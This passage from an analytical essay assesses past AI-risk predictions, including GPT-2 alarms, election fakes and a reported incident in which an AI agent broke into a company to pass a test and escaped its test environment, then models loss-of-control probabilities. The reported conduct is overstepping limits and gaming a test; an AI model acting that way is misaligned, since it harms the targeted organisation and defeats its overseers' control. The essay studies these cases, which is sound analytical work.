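The theory of instrumental convergence predicts that AI systems will adopt harmful means to ordinary ends, and breaking into a company to pass a test is a clear example. People concerned about AI risk never claimed that a system must want power for its own sake. Sceptics also can't dismiss the faulty barriers as peculiar to this case, because companies will make mistakes with more capable systems too.

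The incident should change some parts of a catastrophe estimate more than others. An expert might give a 30 per cent chance to each of the three conditions for a loss of control (ability, tendency and opportunity). If the July attack persuades her to double her figure for tendency, her overall estimate rises from 2.7 to 5.4 per cent. An expert who already put tendency at 90 per cent has almost nothing to revise. Neither learns much about whether AI could resist people determined to switch it off, since OpenAI could still stop its systems when it paused training in September.

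Those pauses will make the next few years harder to interpret. If no worse incident follows, sceptics can say the danger was always small, and people worried about AI can credit the precautions.

### Do the four cases lean one way?

In two of the four cases, GPT-2 and election fakes, people overstated the near-term harm. They understated AI's hacking ability, and sceptics understated the chance that agents would exceed their authority.

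One possible reason is that propaganda works only if strangers see it, believe it and act on it, and any of those steps can fail. An AI system can score well on a hacking test or break out of its test environment without persuading anybody. If this is the reason, dangers that depend on the public would tend to arrive later than experts expect, and those that depend only on the AI system and the computers around it sooner. This explanation fits all four cases, but a rule that fits four cases is easy to find after the fact.

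These are also the cases people remember. GPT-2 became famous because the alarm about it later looked foolish, and the attack on Hugging Face because it was frightening. Few people remember a warning that proved about right or a reassurance that held. The failed predictions about misinformation in 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024 all assumed that cheaper fakes would deceive more people, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to four separate ones.

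The answer also depends on which harm is studied. Kapoor and Narayanan, who found little damage to elections, describe sexual images made without people's consent and child abuse material as real dangers of the same technology. A study of warnings about those harms might have found that experts were right, or not worried enough. A fairer test would check every danger listed in a set of older documents, whether or not it became famous.

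The verdict also depends on when a warning is checked. In November 2019 the GPT-2 warning looked like a false alarm, and by October 2026 it looked premature. A warning without a deadline can come true but can never be proved wrong, so such warnings will look better the longer people wait. The reverse is true of reassurances, which a single event can refute but no number of quiet years can prove. Of the two overstated dangers, the one about the 2024 elections is the clearer error because only it came with a deadline.
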